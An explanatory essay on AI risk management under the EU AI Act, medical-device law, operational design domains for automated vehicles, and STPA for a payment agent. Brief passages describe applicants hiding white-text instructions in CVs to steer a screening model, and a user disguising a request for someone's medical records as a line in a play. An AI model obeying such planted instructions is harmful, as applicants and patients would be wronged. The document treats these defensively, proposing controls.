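Clause 8.3 covers testing in real-world conditions, which the draft defines as temporary testing in the intended setting, outside a laboratory or simulation. Results from the developer's own tests can mislead, as hospitals found with a model for predicting sepsis. VDE points out that clause 9.1 makes the order of controls explicit. The provider must also verify that the controls work (9.2), evaluate the residual risk (9.3) and check that the controls are complete (9.4). If the overall residual risk is unacceptable, the provider must not put the system on the market.

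This sequence closely follows ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the guidance on applying ISO 14971, covers intended use, misuse, safety characteristics and hazards in the same order. The most important similarity between ISO 14971 and the AI draft is how they treat acceptable risk. SIST (2020), the Slovenian edition of ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels. The AI draft has almost the same sentence, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers".

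The maker of an essay-marking system would therefore need a management policy for setting such criteria and a documented process for reaching them, but it could decide for itself how many essays may get the wrong grade.

The draft defines harm differently from ISO 14971. It counts interference with fundamental rights, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination, as harm even when there is no material loss. For example, a pupil is harmed if a stranger reads their private essay through the system, even if the pupil never finds out. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to harm to people's health or rights.

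This makes acceptable levels harder to set. A device maker can count injuries, but there is no obvious acceptable number of privacy violations. The draft also recognises *absolute rights*, which may never be limited, so a provider could hardly set an acceptable level above zero for them. An annex offers help with other rights. The table of contents of the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), lists a section on judging the extent of an interference.

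The text could still change. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. DIN took public comments in Germany until 11 November 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets the two bodies skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time but could leave known faults in the first version. The published standard would give no presumption of compliance until the Official Journal cited it. If everything goes to plan, providers of Annex III systems will have about eight months to apply it before their duties begin.

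Providers will need several other standards. The risk-management draft refers them to prEN 18229-1 for logging, transparency and human oversight, and separate drafts cover bias (prEN 18283) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further along. Its formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Intended use in American medical-device law

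American medical-device law is based on the same idea. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines a device's *intended use* as the use that those responsible for its labelling objectively intend. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer this intent from labels, advertising, the device's design and the circumstances of its sale. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing that each is as safe and effective as an existing device with the same intended use.

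The FDA and the EU treat known departures from that use differently. Since 2021 the regulation has made clear that a company does not intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors use its device that way. Under the AI Act, the same knowledge would make the use foreseeable, and the provider would have to evaluate its risks. The difference is smaller in practice, because many American manufacturers follow ISO 14971, which covers foreseeable misuse. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for devices, which manufacturers commonly use with ISO 14971.

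Developers update AI models more often than most medical devices, and some updates would normally need a new review. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024 and updated in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Changes that follow the plan need no new application, but they should keep the device within its intended use. For example, a company could use a plan to retrain a stroke detector on images from a new brand of scanner, but not to make it recommend drugs.

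The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after release. A change does not count as a substantial modification requiring a new assessment if the provider specified it in the original assessment and documented it.

### A CV-screening tool from purpose to controls

Annex III covers recruitment systems, including those that filter job applications. Some systems for listed uses can be exempt from the high-risk category if they pose little risk. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, and a tool that ranks applicants almost certainly profiles them.

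Suppose a company writes this purpose statement: "The tool ranks applications for warehouse and office jobs in Ireland, using CVs in English and criteria that a recruiter enters. Trained recruiters use the ranking to decide which applications to read first, and a person decides whom to interview." The language and types of job determine what test data the company needs, and designers can infer from "read first" that the tool should have no power to reject anybody. A purpose such as "improves hiring" would leave both the test data and the limit on the tool's power undecided.

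The company next considers misuse. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 9 into questions for providers of such tools, including which misuse scenarios are foreseeable. A busy recruiter might read only the tool's top 20 applications and reject the rest. A manager might enter "digital native" as a criterion, which favours younger people. An employer might use the tool to hire nurses, although nobody has tested it for that role, or connect it to software that sends rejection emails.

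Other hazards arise even when the tool is used properly. It could mark people down for gaps in their careers, which would particularly affect mothers and people who have been ill. It could misread foreign qualifications. Applicants could also attack it by hiding instructions to the model in white text on a white page. The company can then match controls to these hazards.

| Problem | Design | Added protection | Information for recruiters |
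|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters reject low-ranked applicants unread | No reject button and no link to automatic emails | A random sample of low-ranked CVs in each reading list | The ranking is only an order for reading |
| Criteria favour younger people | Recruiters choose mainly from tested criteria | A filter flags suspicious terms that they add | Examples of unlawful criteria |
| Career gaps lower the score | The model sees the length of each job but not the dates | Regular comparison of results for men and women | Remaining differences found in tests |
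| Applicants hide instructions in CVs | The tool reads only text that a person could see | A warning when the file contains other text | How to review a flagged CV |
| The tool cannot read a CV | Unreadable CVs go to a recruiter, not to the bottom | An alert if many CVs fail | Supported file types and languages |

Some of these controls have drawbacks. Keeping names and photographs from the model makes direct discrimination harder, but the company still needs to know applicants' characteristics to test for bias. The amended Act lets the company use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this testing only where strictly necessary and under safeguards, including deleting the data once the company has corrected the bias.

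The company also has to set its thresholds before testing. Suppose it decides that at least 90 per cent of qualified applicants must end up in the group that recruiters read first, and that the rates for men and women may differ by at most three percentage points. It then tests the tool on 400 men and 400 women whom experienced recruiters have judged to be qualified. The tool puts 368 of the men (92 per cent) and 352 of the women (88 per cent) in that group. It meets the overall threshold exactly, but the four-point difference between men and women exceeds the limit.

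The result is also less certain than it looks. The 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/400 + 0.88 × 0.12/400) ≈ 0.041,

or about four points either way. The true difference could be close to zero or as much as eight points. Suppose the company improved the tool, and a new test found no difference at all. It would still need about 770 qualified applicants of each sex to be reasonably sure that the true difference was no more than three points. A useful threshold therefore states how confident the company has to be as well as how large a difference it will accept, which is presumably why Article 9 asks for probabilistic thresholds.

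If the tool passes, the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, puts the test results and limits in the instructions, and collects data from employers to see whether the results hold.

### When the employer also uses it for dismissals

Now suppose an employer has to cut 10 of its 40 warehouse jobs and runs its workers' CVs through the tool. The software is the same, and the use is still high-risk because Annex III also covers decisions on ending employment. But most of what the provider established no longer applies.

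The tests showed how well the tool finds applicants worth interviewing but provided no evidence about who does the job well. The employer's copies of the CVs also date from when each person was hired, so somebody who has run the loading bay for 15 years might appear to have hardly any experience. The tool could easily pick out the oldest workers for dismissal.

The harm is also more severe, because a dismissed worker loses an income and may not get the job back even after winning a complaint, whereas a rejected applicant loses one opportunity and can apply elsewhere. Under the draft standard, people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood can count as a vulnerable group, which the provider must consider specifically.

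Some of the controls stop working as well. Comparing the results for men and women is of little use with 40 people, because only an extreme difference would stand out from chance. A random sample of low-ranked CVs makes no sense when every worker deserves an individual review. The employer would instead need controls such as these:

- a block on data about sickness, parental leave and union membership
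- current evidence about each person's work, with written reasons for each proposed dismissal
- a manager with the authority and time to reject the tool's ranking
- a chance for workers to correct errors before a dismissal takes effect

Even then, a careful provider might well conclude that ranking CVs is an unsound basis for dismissal and that the right control is to prevent that use, for example by having the tool refuse uploads from the employer's personnel system.

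The declared purpose helps to decide who is responsible. The employer ignored the instructions by using the system to choose whom to dismiss, and under Article 25 it may take on the provider's duties. The provider may still be responsible as well, because this misuse is quite easy to foresee. Its customers are human resources departments, which hold staff CVs and sometimes have to choose whom to dismiss. If its sales brochure promised help with "workforce decisions", dismissals could be part of the intended purpose, and the provider should have tested for them.

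### Are "foreseeable" and "acceptable" too vague?

Critics object that the whole process depends on terms too vague to guide a designer. For example, the terms don't establish how likely a misuse must be to count as reasonably foreseeable, or whether a difference of three points between men and women is acceptable, or ten. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the Act's criteria are often abstract and that neither the original impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines provide a specific method for calculating risk. The problem is worse for recruitment tools because the Act lets their providers assess their own compliance, so the same company can choose the threshold, run the test and declare that it has passed.

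One reply is that no fixed level would suit both a tool for sorting post and one that controls a ventilator. Medical-device makers have also worked for years with a standard that lets them set acceptable levels. This is evidence that companies can follow such a process, but weaker evidence that AI providers will choose good levels, because device makers can draw on records of injuries and outside bodies review many of the riskier devices.

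Defenders can also point out that the provider must record its criteria and set its thresholds before testing. An inspector or a court can then ask why the provider chose ten points when a competitor chose three. This makes a lax threshold easier to challenge, though usually only after the system is in use.

Lawmakers can make the terms more concrete for particular harms. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems intended to generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Testers can check whether an outcome is reproducible by trying to produce it, which is a much more concrete test than whether it is "foreseeable" alone. They still have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

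Guidance could do the same for other uses. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for setting the strictness of requirements such as data governance, transparency and human oversight.

The objection is weaker for "foreseeable" than for "acceptable". A provider can make reasonable guesses about misuse by considering who has the tool, what they want and what has gone wrong with similar products. Monitoring will reveal some of what the provider missed. Predicting misuse is much harder when the system is general-purpose and its possible uses have no obvious end.

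What is acceptable remains a value judgement, but the provider of the CV tool could at least compare it with recruiters who work without it. If the recruiters overlook 15 per cent of qualified women and the tool overlooks 12 per cent, that is a reason to use the tool. But if the recruiters overlook only 5 per cent of qualified men, they are a poor standard of fairness.

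## Starting from the conditions of operation

A purpose statement is informative for a CV-ranking tool but much less so for a driverless vehicle. "Carrying passengers" describes both a shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace and a taxi that crosses a city in a snowstorm. The taxi is far more dangerous because the traffic is fast, people may step into the road and its cameras have a poor view.

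Engineers who certify vehicles and aircraft start from the conditions of operation. An aircraft's approval comes with limits on weight, speed and altitude, and many light aircraft are not approved to fly into known icing. Engineers do this mainly because a million kilometres of safe driving in the Arizona sun is weak evidence that a vehicle will drive safely in Hamburg fog. Conditions are also easier to test and enforce than purposes. Testers can reproduce heavy rain on a track, and software can stop a vehicle from setting off when a sensor detects it, but no sensor can detect whether a trip still counts as "carrying passengers".

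The list of a system's operating conditions is called its operational design domain (ODD). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on weather, place and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

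### Writing the list

ISO 34503, a voluntary standard from 2023, gives engineers a common vocabulary for ODDs, with three main categories. *Scenery* covers what stays in place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels and roadworks. *Environmental conditions* include weather, dust or smoke, lighting and radio connections. *Dynamic elements* are other road users and the vehicle's own movement.

Suppose a company plans a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital 3 km away. Its ODD might begin like this:

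| Category | Inside the ODD | Outside | How the shuttle can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | The mapped route, including its four types of junction | Roadworks that close a lane | Position on the map; notices from the city |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight; rain up to 5 mm an hour; sensor range of at least 20 m | Night, snow, ice | Clock, rain gauge, thermometer, test of sensor range |
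| Dynamic elements | Cars, buses, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians; own speed up to 40 km/h | Processions, horses | Cameras and laser scanner; speedometer |

The numbers matter because two testers could disagree about whether rain is "light", but not about whether it exceeds 5 mm an hour. Conditions can also depend on one another, so the company might allow 40 km/h on a dry road and only 30 km/h on a wet one.

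The company also has to decide how to treat conditions the list leaves out. If everything unlisted is outside the ODD, the shuttle should stop for a flooded lane even though nobody thought of floods, but it may also stop for a harmless inflatable snowman. If everything unlisted is inside the ODD, the shuttle will run more reliably, but the company is claiming it can handle conditions it never considered. The first default is safer for a vehicle that can stop without much trouble.

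Engineers then compare the ODD with the *target operational domain*, the conditions in which the customer wants to use the vehicle. The hospital probably wants service on winter evenings, which the ODD doesn't cover. Engineers find this gap before the sale, so the company can improve the shuttle or the hospital can keep a bus and driver for those hours.

### From conditions to tests and a safe stop

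Each condition in the list leads to tests. The European Commission's regulation divides test scenarios into three groups. *Nominal* scenarios are ordinary situations inside the ODD, such as a cyclist ahead. *Critical* scenarios include very unlikely events and difficult conditions, such as low sun that blinds the cameras. In *failure* scenarios, part of the vehicle breaks.

A narrow ODD keeps the number of tests manageable. With four types of junction, three levels of rain, two levels of daylight and five kinds of road user, the shuttle has 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 basic combinations. Adding snow and darkness would double that to 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240. Each combination needs several versions because a cyclist, for example, may cross 15 m or 40 m ahead, slowly or fast.

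Conditions also determine the design. A vehicle's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. Suppose the shuttle takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² to spare its standing passengers. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) it needs 5.6 + 20.6 ≈ 26 m to stop. If fog cuts the sensor range to 20 m, the shuttle will hit a stationary object that it first detects at that distance. At 30 km/h it needs only about 16 m. The company can therefore make the shuttle slow to 30 km/h whenever the range falls below 30 m, and take it out of service below 20 m.

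To enforce these limits, the shuttle needs a monitor that detects when the vehicle is about to leave the ODD and a fallback that brings it to a safe state. The European Commission calls this fallback a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which ends with the vehicle stable and stopped. The monitor has to trigger the manoeuvre early enough for the vehicle to complete it. The warning time varies, since rain usually builds up over minutes but a lorry can spray mud over a camera in an instant.

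Stopping is also dangerous in some places, such as a level crossing. The engineering association SAE proposed guidance on new UN rules in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under this proposal, a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) should aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not a person on board is supposed to be ready to take over.

Driver-assistance systems can have looser boundaries because a person is driving. Under the UN rule on these systems, as published by the European Union, a system might not recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to be in control at all times. A driverless shuttle has no such backup, so its maker must tell the approval authority how the design keeps it safe when conditions exceed the ODD.

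### How conditions change the risk class

Operating conditions also determine how carefully a company must build each part. The main standard for this in cars, ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

The work starts with an *item definition*, which describes the system's function, environment and interfaces. For the shuttle's brakes, the function is to slow the vehicle on command. The environment includes the route, temperatures and wet roads. The interfaces are with the driving computer that sends commands, the battery that supplies power and the other systems that use the brakes' wheel-speed readings. Without this description, the brake team and the computer team might each assume that the other's system filters out absurd commands.

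Engineers then consider what each malfunction could do in each driving situation, and they rate three factors:

- *Severity* runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may well not survive).
- *Exposure* is how often the vehicle is in the situation. E4 means more than 10 per cent of operating time, E3 is 1 to 10 per cent, E2 is less than 1 per cent, and E1 is rarer still.
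- *Controllability* is whether the people involved can avoid the harm. At C1 nearly everyone can, and at C3 fewer than 90 per cent can.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Adding the three numbers gives the same result: a total of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

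Suppose the brakes fail while a pedestrian is crossing in front of the shuttle. The pedestrian could die (S3). Pedestrians are near the route for much of the day (E4). There is no driver to swerve, and few pedestrians could jump clear in time (C3). The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the brakes need ASIL D.

Now suppose the city puts the shuttle in a fenced lane, where pedestrians can get in front of it for less than 1 per cent of its operating time, or about seven minutes in a twelve-hour day. Severity and controllability stay the same but exposure falls to E2, so the sum is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, which gives ASIL B.

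| Class | Target for dangerous random hardware failures | Single faults that the hardware must avoid or catch | Code that unit tests should cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No target | Every statement |
| B | Less than one in 10 million hours | 90% | Every statement and branch |
| C | Less than one in 10 million hours | 97% | Every branch |
| D | Less than one in 100 million hours | 99% | Every branch, and each condition's separate effect on a decision |

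The hardware targets are recommendations for class B and requirements for C and D. Class D also needs a safety assessor from outside the department that developed the system.

Because a lower class saves so much work, designers have an incentive to rate exposure low. ISO 26262 restricts this in several ways. Designers may not lower the rating because few vehicles will have the system, since the danger to a pedestrian in front of a shuttle is the same whether the company sells ten or a million. They also may not divide situations so finely that each one looks rare. For example, if it rains 8 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of trips are at dusk and the shuttle spends 5 per cent of its time at junctions, then rainy junctions at dusk account for only 0.04 per cent of operating time. A designer who divided all driving this finely could rate every situation E2 or lower, even though together they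 cover all of the shuttle's operating time.

Designers must also rate the system as if it had no safety mechanisms of its own. A software boundary that keeps the shuttle in its lane could not lower the class if it were part of the system under assessment, but a physical fence could if the company had good reason to expect it to stay. If the hospital later opened a gate in the fence, exposure could return to E4, and brakes built to class B would no longer be good enough.

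### Parts that learn

ISO 26262 fits a brake controller better than a neural network that recognises pedestrians. The network can miss a person in a wheelchair even when all the hardware works and the code has no bugs. Testing every branch of the code would not reveal this failure, because the network's behaviour comes mostly from its training data. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) concludes that engineers cannot feasibly understand such components in the detail they normally need for high confidence.

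ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends the car standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, not a full international standard. Besides hardware faults and design errors, it covers *output insufficiencies*, where the model's output is not good enough for safety. Developers derive safety requirements for the model, refine the definition of its inputs, and analyse how gaps in the data could cause harm. They then use measurements and reasoning to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

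Refining the inputs is the step most closely related to the ODD. The shuttle's list has a one-word entry, "pedestrians", which has to be expanded for the network into a description of what the camera will capture, including wheelchairs, umbrellas, crutches and people half hidden by a bus. On a hospital route, patients with walking frames should make up a good part of the training and test data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes the *operational domain* of the whole AI-based system from the *operational design domain* of the learned component inside it. For an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway, the operational domain specifies the airports, weather and types of approach, while the operational design domain specifies properties of the picture, such as brightness, blur and the apparent size of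 the runway.

The network's domain need not match the aircraft's. Engineers may train the network on steeper approaches than pilots will fly, so that it works well up to the permitted limit. In thick cloud, the camera image may be outside the network's domain while the aircraft is still within its own, because the crew can switch the camera system off and land with other instruments. Keeping the domains separate therefore lets designers disable one component without abandoning the flight.

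The terms can confuse people who work in both industries. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in a database of vehicle rules, defines the ODD as the conditions for which engineers designed a feature of an automated driving system, such as motorway driving. This is closer to what EASA calls the operational domain. EASA started turning its guidance into formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025.

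### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some limits are easy to monitor. Ordinary software can compare the shuttle's position with a map and its rain gauge reading with a threshold. It is much harder to detect that a camera image is unlike anything the network has learned to interpret.

Software for this is called an *out-of-distribution detector*. A simple one raises an alarm when the network's confidence in its best answer is low. This often fails because networks can be very confident about pictures unlike any they were trained on. Other detectors compare the network's internal response to a picture with its responses to the training pictures, and raise an alarm if the difference is large. In either case the developer has to choose a threshold, and a stricter one catches more unfamiliar pictures but also rejects more ordinary ones.

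Detectors are better at recognising an unfamiliar picture when it looks very different from the familiar ones. OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, tested how well detectors could tell photographs of 1,000 familiar categories from photographs of other things. Given pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph, one of the strongest methods gave the unfamiliar one the higher strangeness score about 96 per cent of the time when the two kinds looked very different. This fell to about 78 per cent when the unfamiliar things resembled the familiar categories. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Newer detectors may well do better, but the hard cases matter most on a road, where an unfamiliar vehicle still looks much like a vehicle.

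False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of ordinary pictures. At ten pictures a second, the shuttle would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. The developer could require five alarms in a row before the shuttle stops. If the errors were independent, the probability that any given run of five pictures would all cause false alarms would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million, which is roughly one false stop in 90 hours. But pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause five in a row.

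Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about backup systems. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Testing cannot feasibly confirm that independence, and some scenes are hard for every system.

A detector of this kind also measures something slightly different from an ODD monitor. A pedestrian in a dragon costume is within the shuttle's ODD, but the picture may be unlike any in the training data. Black ice may look like an ordinary wet road, even though it is outside the ODD. The shuttle therefore needs both monitors, and for detecting ice, a thermometer is probably more useful than a better neural network.

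Whatever checks that the system is within its ODD has to be trustworthy too. Bloomfield and Rushby propose making this easier with *micro-ODDs*, small sets of conditions that each have their own conventional safety system. In slow traffic, forward radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, conventional software could use cameras to look further ahead and reduce the speed. A detector would identify the current micro-ODD and select the matching safety system. They think the detector might be simple enough to build without AI. This seems plausible for telling a motorway from a traffic jam, but less so for telling rain from spray.

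### Safety cases and the new UN rules

Monitors are imperfect and testing is never complete, so the maker has to argue that the whole arrangement is safe enough. A *safety case* sets out that argument as a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), covers how to write and assess a safety case.

UL 4600 lists many topics that the safety case should cover, such as whether the training data represents the ODD and what the vehicle does if it misjudges its conditions. It doesn't set a minimum standard for the vehicle's driving. Its most useful addition for machine learning is probably the *safety performance indicator*, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case holds in service. If the shuttle's safety case includes the claim that the monitor detects heavy rain within ten seconds, the company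 can compare its logs with weather records. If the monitor often takes a minute, the company has to change either the monitor or the argument.

The new UN rules on automated driving also rely on safety cases. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved the same rules in two votes in June 2026 because two overlapping groups have separate agreements on vehicle standards. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part and backed the rules unanimously. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add them to the 1998 agreement.

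The rules cover vehicles that can do all the driving within a defined ODD, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, lists what manufacturers must describe: geographic limits, types and condition of roads, speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. These items fit well into the three categories of ISO 34503.

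The draft's driving requirements are general, such as that the driving system must not cause a collision, and it sets no numerical targets. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulators check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover the reasonably foreseeable conditions, and the manufacturer keeps monitoring the vehicles on the road.

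This flexibility makes sense because no single set of track tests would suit both a parking system and a motorway lorry, but it also makes approval depend heavily on the assessor's skill. A weak assessor could accept a long safety case whose list of scenarios omits something obvious, such as fire engines. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

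The two sets of rules differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement, is not in force yet, but it will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The version under the 1998 agreement is a template that each country can choose to put into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not, although the template may still influence American regulators.

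Some countries already have binding rules or will soon. The European Commission's regulation covers vehicles in predefined areas, on predefined routes and in car parks, and a March 2026 European Union amendment added detailed specifications for automated parking. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day as the UN notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

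### An ODD for any AI system

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, proposed extending this method beyond vehicles. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that most AI audits examine a model's general properties without establishing where people will use it. A general model has too many applications, and therefore too many risks, to assess this way. Aviation authorities do not certify a "generic" vehicle for every kind of transport, and Khlaaf saw no reason to treat language models differently. Khlaaf therefore recommended that developers assess the risks of each intended use separately.

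Khlaaf's ODD has five categories:

- *application or domain*, such as health or finance
- *users and agents*, including the people whose data the system uses and any human reviewers
- *vector*, the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as training data or a user interface
- *protected characteristics*, such as age, race or disability
- *assets*, such as data, computing power or money

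Assessors work through the combinations and record the hazards they find. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier, the application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the training images do not properly represent some groups of patients, so the classifier is more likely to miss cancer on darker skin. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning the harm is critical and probable. Assessors then propose mitigations, which become safety requirements, and repeat the rating until the remaining risk is acceptable.

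The method is good at finding hazards that a general accuracy test would miss. But Khlaaf's categories are only partly operating conditions. "Health" and "end user" can limit where a system runs, while "race" and "money" mostly indicate who or what could be harmed. A shuttle can avoid driving in snow, but a hospital could hardly make a classifier safe by refusing to examine patients with dark skin, and would need better data instead.

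Khlaaf also does not say how to estimate the likelihood of harm. Under ISO 26262, assessors can at least measure exposure as a share of operating time. An assessor of a chatbot could similarly count how many conversations involve children or medical questions, but would still not know how often the model will give a harmful answer.

The main objection to extending ODDs to language models is that open-ended language has no natural list of conditions. Roads have lanes, weather and a limited number of things that move, whereas a user can type anything. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an analysis of a general-purpose model would have to consider every function people might ask of it and every environment in which they might use it.

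Restricting the model to one application reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the hospital at the end of the shuttle route puts a chatbot on its website to help patients with appointments. Ordinary software can check some conditions, such as whether the patient has logged in, the length of the message and the type of file attached. Other conditions depend on meaning, such as whether the patient is asking for a diagnosis or is in distress. Recognising these usually requires another language model, which can also make mistakes.

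A vehicle's camera system has a similar problem, since it also needs a learned component to recognise a pedestrian. The important difference is that language, unlike fog, can be deliberately misleading. For example, a user can disguise a request for somebody else's medical records as a line in a play.

The most promising response is to limit what the system can do with language instead of listing everything people might say. Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis feasible for systems with a specific function. For example, a medical advice system doesn't need to send its language model queries about making chemical weapons, and its designers can make such queries impossible. They also describe systems that answer from a fixed set of documents, and ones whose outputs a conventional program can check. One such system, which uses repeated prompts to extract data from materials science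 papers, achieved about 90 per cent precision. That may be enough for a scientist who checks the results, but it would be poor for a system that tells patients when to come in for surgery.

Later work on AI agents takes a similar approach. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones, such as coding assistants with access to files, commands and the internet. For domain-specific agents, it proposes symbolic guardrails, which are explicit rules outside the model. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) proposes a "domain interface" that gives an AI system the technical, legal and institutional constraints of its field in a form it can use. This could help the people who run the hospital's chatbot write down what it may do. As with any written instructions to a model, the important constraints still need to be enforced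 from outside the model.

The chatbot also needs an equivalent of the shuttle's safe stop. For most questions outside its domain, it can say that it only handles appointments and pass the patient to staff. If a patient types that they have chest pain, that reply could be as dangerous as stopping on a level crossing. The designers would have to include emergencies in the list of conditions, even though they are outside the chatbot's purpose, and have the chatbot show the emergency number immediately.

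## Starting from the connections to other systems

The hospital chatbot can do little harm while it only answers questions about appointments. If the hospital connects it to the booking system, the patient records and an email account, it can cancel an operation or email a patient's test results to a stranger, even though its purpose and website haven't changed.

Connections determine how far a mistake can spread, and they can create dangers that none of the connected parts has alone. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a moving ferry do exactly that, so the devices disabled the rental cars, and the ferries were stuck until tow trucks arrived. The devices and the ferries had both worked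 as intended, so testing them separately would probably not have revealed the problem.

Safety engineers have traditionally divided a system into parts, estimated how often each part fails and combined the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together. That was roughly true of older electromechanical machines but is often false of systems with a lot of software. They therefore treat safety as a control problem, in which designers set limits on how the parts behave and interact, and make sure those limits are enforced.

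If harm can arise from how the parts interact, some controls belong on the connections between them, which are also a convenient place to put controls. A developer cannot easily tell why a language model decided to pay an invoice, but ordinary software can read the payment order and compare the amount and account number with a list.

### The four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such problems. For example, the agent that pays a company's suppliers might send its orders to an outside payment service.

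The company first defines the purpose of the analysis. It lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as losing money or a supplier, and then the hazards, which in STPA are system states that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that money leaves the account without a valid debt. Another is that a valid invoice stays unpaid after its due date. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "every payment must match one valid, unpaid invoice".

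The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. A clerk instructs the agent, the agent sends orders to the payment service, and the service moves the money. The service reports the status of each payment back to the agent, and the agent reports to the clerk. The diagram can immediately reveal gaps, such as the clerk having no way to stop the agent.

In the third step, the company looks for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which an action can be unsafe.

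| The agent's order is unsafe because | Example | Possible control on the link |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | A valid invoice stays unpaid | An alert shortly before each due date |
| The agent gives it | The agent pays an invoice twice | The service rejects a second order for the same invoice |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the goods arrive | The service requires a delivery confirmation |
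| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends | Every recurring payment has an end date |

The last row applies only to actions that continue over time, such as recurring payments. Context matters in every row because an order to pay is not unsafe in itself, so a complete description names the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, the agent (controller) gives (type) a payment order (action) for an invoice it has already paid (context), so money that is not owed leaves the account (hazard).

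The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the agent orders a payment of €4,200. The service takes 40 seconds to confirm it, but the agent waits only 30 seconds before it records the payment as failed and tries again. The supplier receives €8,400. The agent is supposed to retry failed payments and the service is supposed to carry out valid orders, so both worked as designed. A service that rejects repeated invoice numbers would prevent this, but a more capable language model might not. The company also looks for ways a correct order could fail, such as the bank returning a payment because the supplier has closed its account.

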